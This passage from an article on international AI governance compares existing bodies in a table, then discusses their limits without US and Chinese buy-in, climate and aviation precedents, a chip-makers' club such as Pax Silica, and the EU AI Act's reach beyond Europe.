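| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss non-military AI policy | Open to all 193 UN members | Mostly from the panel | None | None |
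| Council of Europe convention | Protect rights and democracy | Signers include the EU, US, Britain, Canada and Japan | Depends on each country | Depends on national law | Countries report to one another |
| AI summits | Issue declarations and gather company pledges | 86 countries signed in New Delhi | High, through the safety report | None | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Improve and compare testing | Ten founding members, without China | High | Through each institute | None |
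| G7 and OECD reporting | Publish companies' accounts of their own practices | Companies that volunteer | Moderate | None | None |
| Paris Call | Build common testing and incident warnings | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch list | From companies and institutes | "Where appropriate" | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Help countries develop AI | 29 signers | Not yet clear | None announced | None announced |

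Sceptics think none of this matters much without the United States and China. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, according to the United Nations report. Rules that neither country accepts would mostly bind countries that are not building frontier models. The 2022 synthesis of treaty research also supports the sceptics, because none of these bodies can impose penalties.

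Others reply that governments need to agree on facts and methods before they can agree on limits. Fudan University sees the UN panel's early consensus as a template the dialogue can build on. Climate policy began this way, with governments setting up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and adopting a framework convention four years later.

But annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Countries that accepted the science still disagreed about who should pay for cuts. Climate scientists also have an advantage over AI researchers, because they can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. And AI may change too fast for a similar wait.

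Aviation is a more encouraging precedent. An international commission began setting technical standards after a 1919 convention that the United States signed but never ratified. When governments founded ICAO in 1944, with American leadership, they could build on 25 years of common rules. A body can therefore do useful work before a leading power joins. However, airlines needed common rules to fly abroad safely, whereas an AI company can sell its model in most countries without them.

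The sceptics are right that the existing bodies cannot restrain a developer or a powerful state, but they undervalue the definitions and testing methods these bodies produce, which legislators in California and China have already found useful. One participant in the July discussion compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new rules. The UN would not need much power for that role, but the institutions would have to be willing to follow it.

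### A club of chip-making countries

A small group of countries could act without waiting for the UN. At several steps in making AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. These companies include TSMC in Taiwan; ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines; and Nvidia in the United States, which designs the chips. Together, the governments of these countries could cut off the chip supply of anyone who broke agreed safety rules.

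Pax Silica has roughly the right members for an international AI body, but the United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the Netherlands, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately. Its declaration is not binding, and critics say it has no public plan. Under one of its projects, the State Department wants to build a system that would certify where shipments of chips come from and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The system could still be useful for safety, because inspectors enforcing an AI treaty would need similar records.

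Such a club would have little power over the United States, its leader. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory deny chips or chipmaking machines to American companies, but both rely on the United States for their security. Since the US government's hold on Fable 5, some Pax Silica countries have been worried about losing access to American models. The club would also give China another reason to make its own chips.

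Excluded countries would also have good reason to object. The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. UN India reports that Guterres argued in New Delhi that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". A club could partly answer this objection by publishing its rules and admitting any country that met them.

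### EU law outside Europe

The EU can already influence foreign developers through its own law. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and it follows them everywhere if making a separate European version is too expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules through trade the "Brussels effect".

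How much a European AI rule benefits people outside Europe depends on the rule. Suppose a required safety test costs a company $20 million and training a separate model for Europe would cost $1 billion. The company will test one model and sell it worldwide, so customers in Kenya or Brazil also benefit. But a company can cheaply switch off a feature for European users or delay a release in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new image-reading models from the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules.

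EU law has secured commitments from some companies that did not sign voluntary declarations. Google did not sign the Paris Call, but in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. The European Commission can inspect and fine developers, but none of the bodies in the table can do either.

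People outside Europe did not elect the legislators who wrote these rules, and foreign governments can press the EU to weaken them. President Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has since finalised a 16-month delay to the Act's rules for high-risk uses, although the lack of technical standards was also a reason for the delay.

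The Act's reach also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. It does not cover military AI, and it largely leaves out models that a developer uses only internally. A company could spend months using a very capable model to design the next one before European officials had any power over it.
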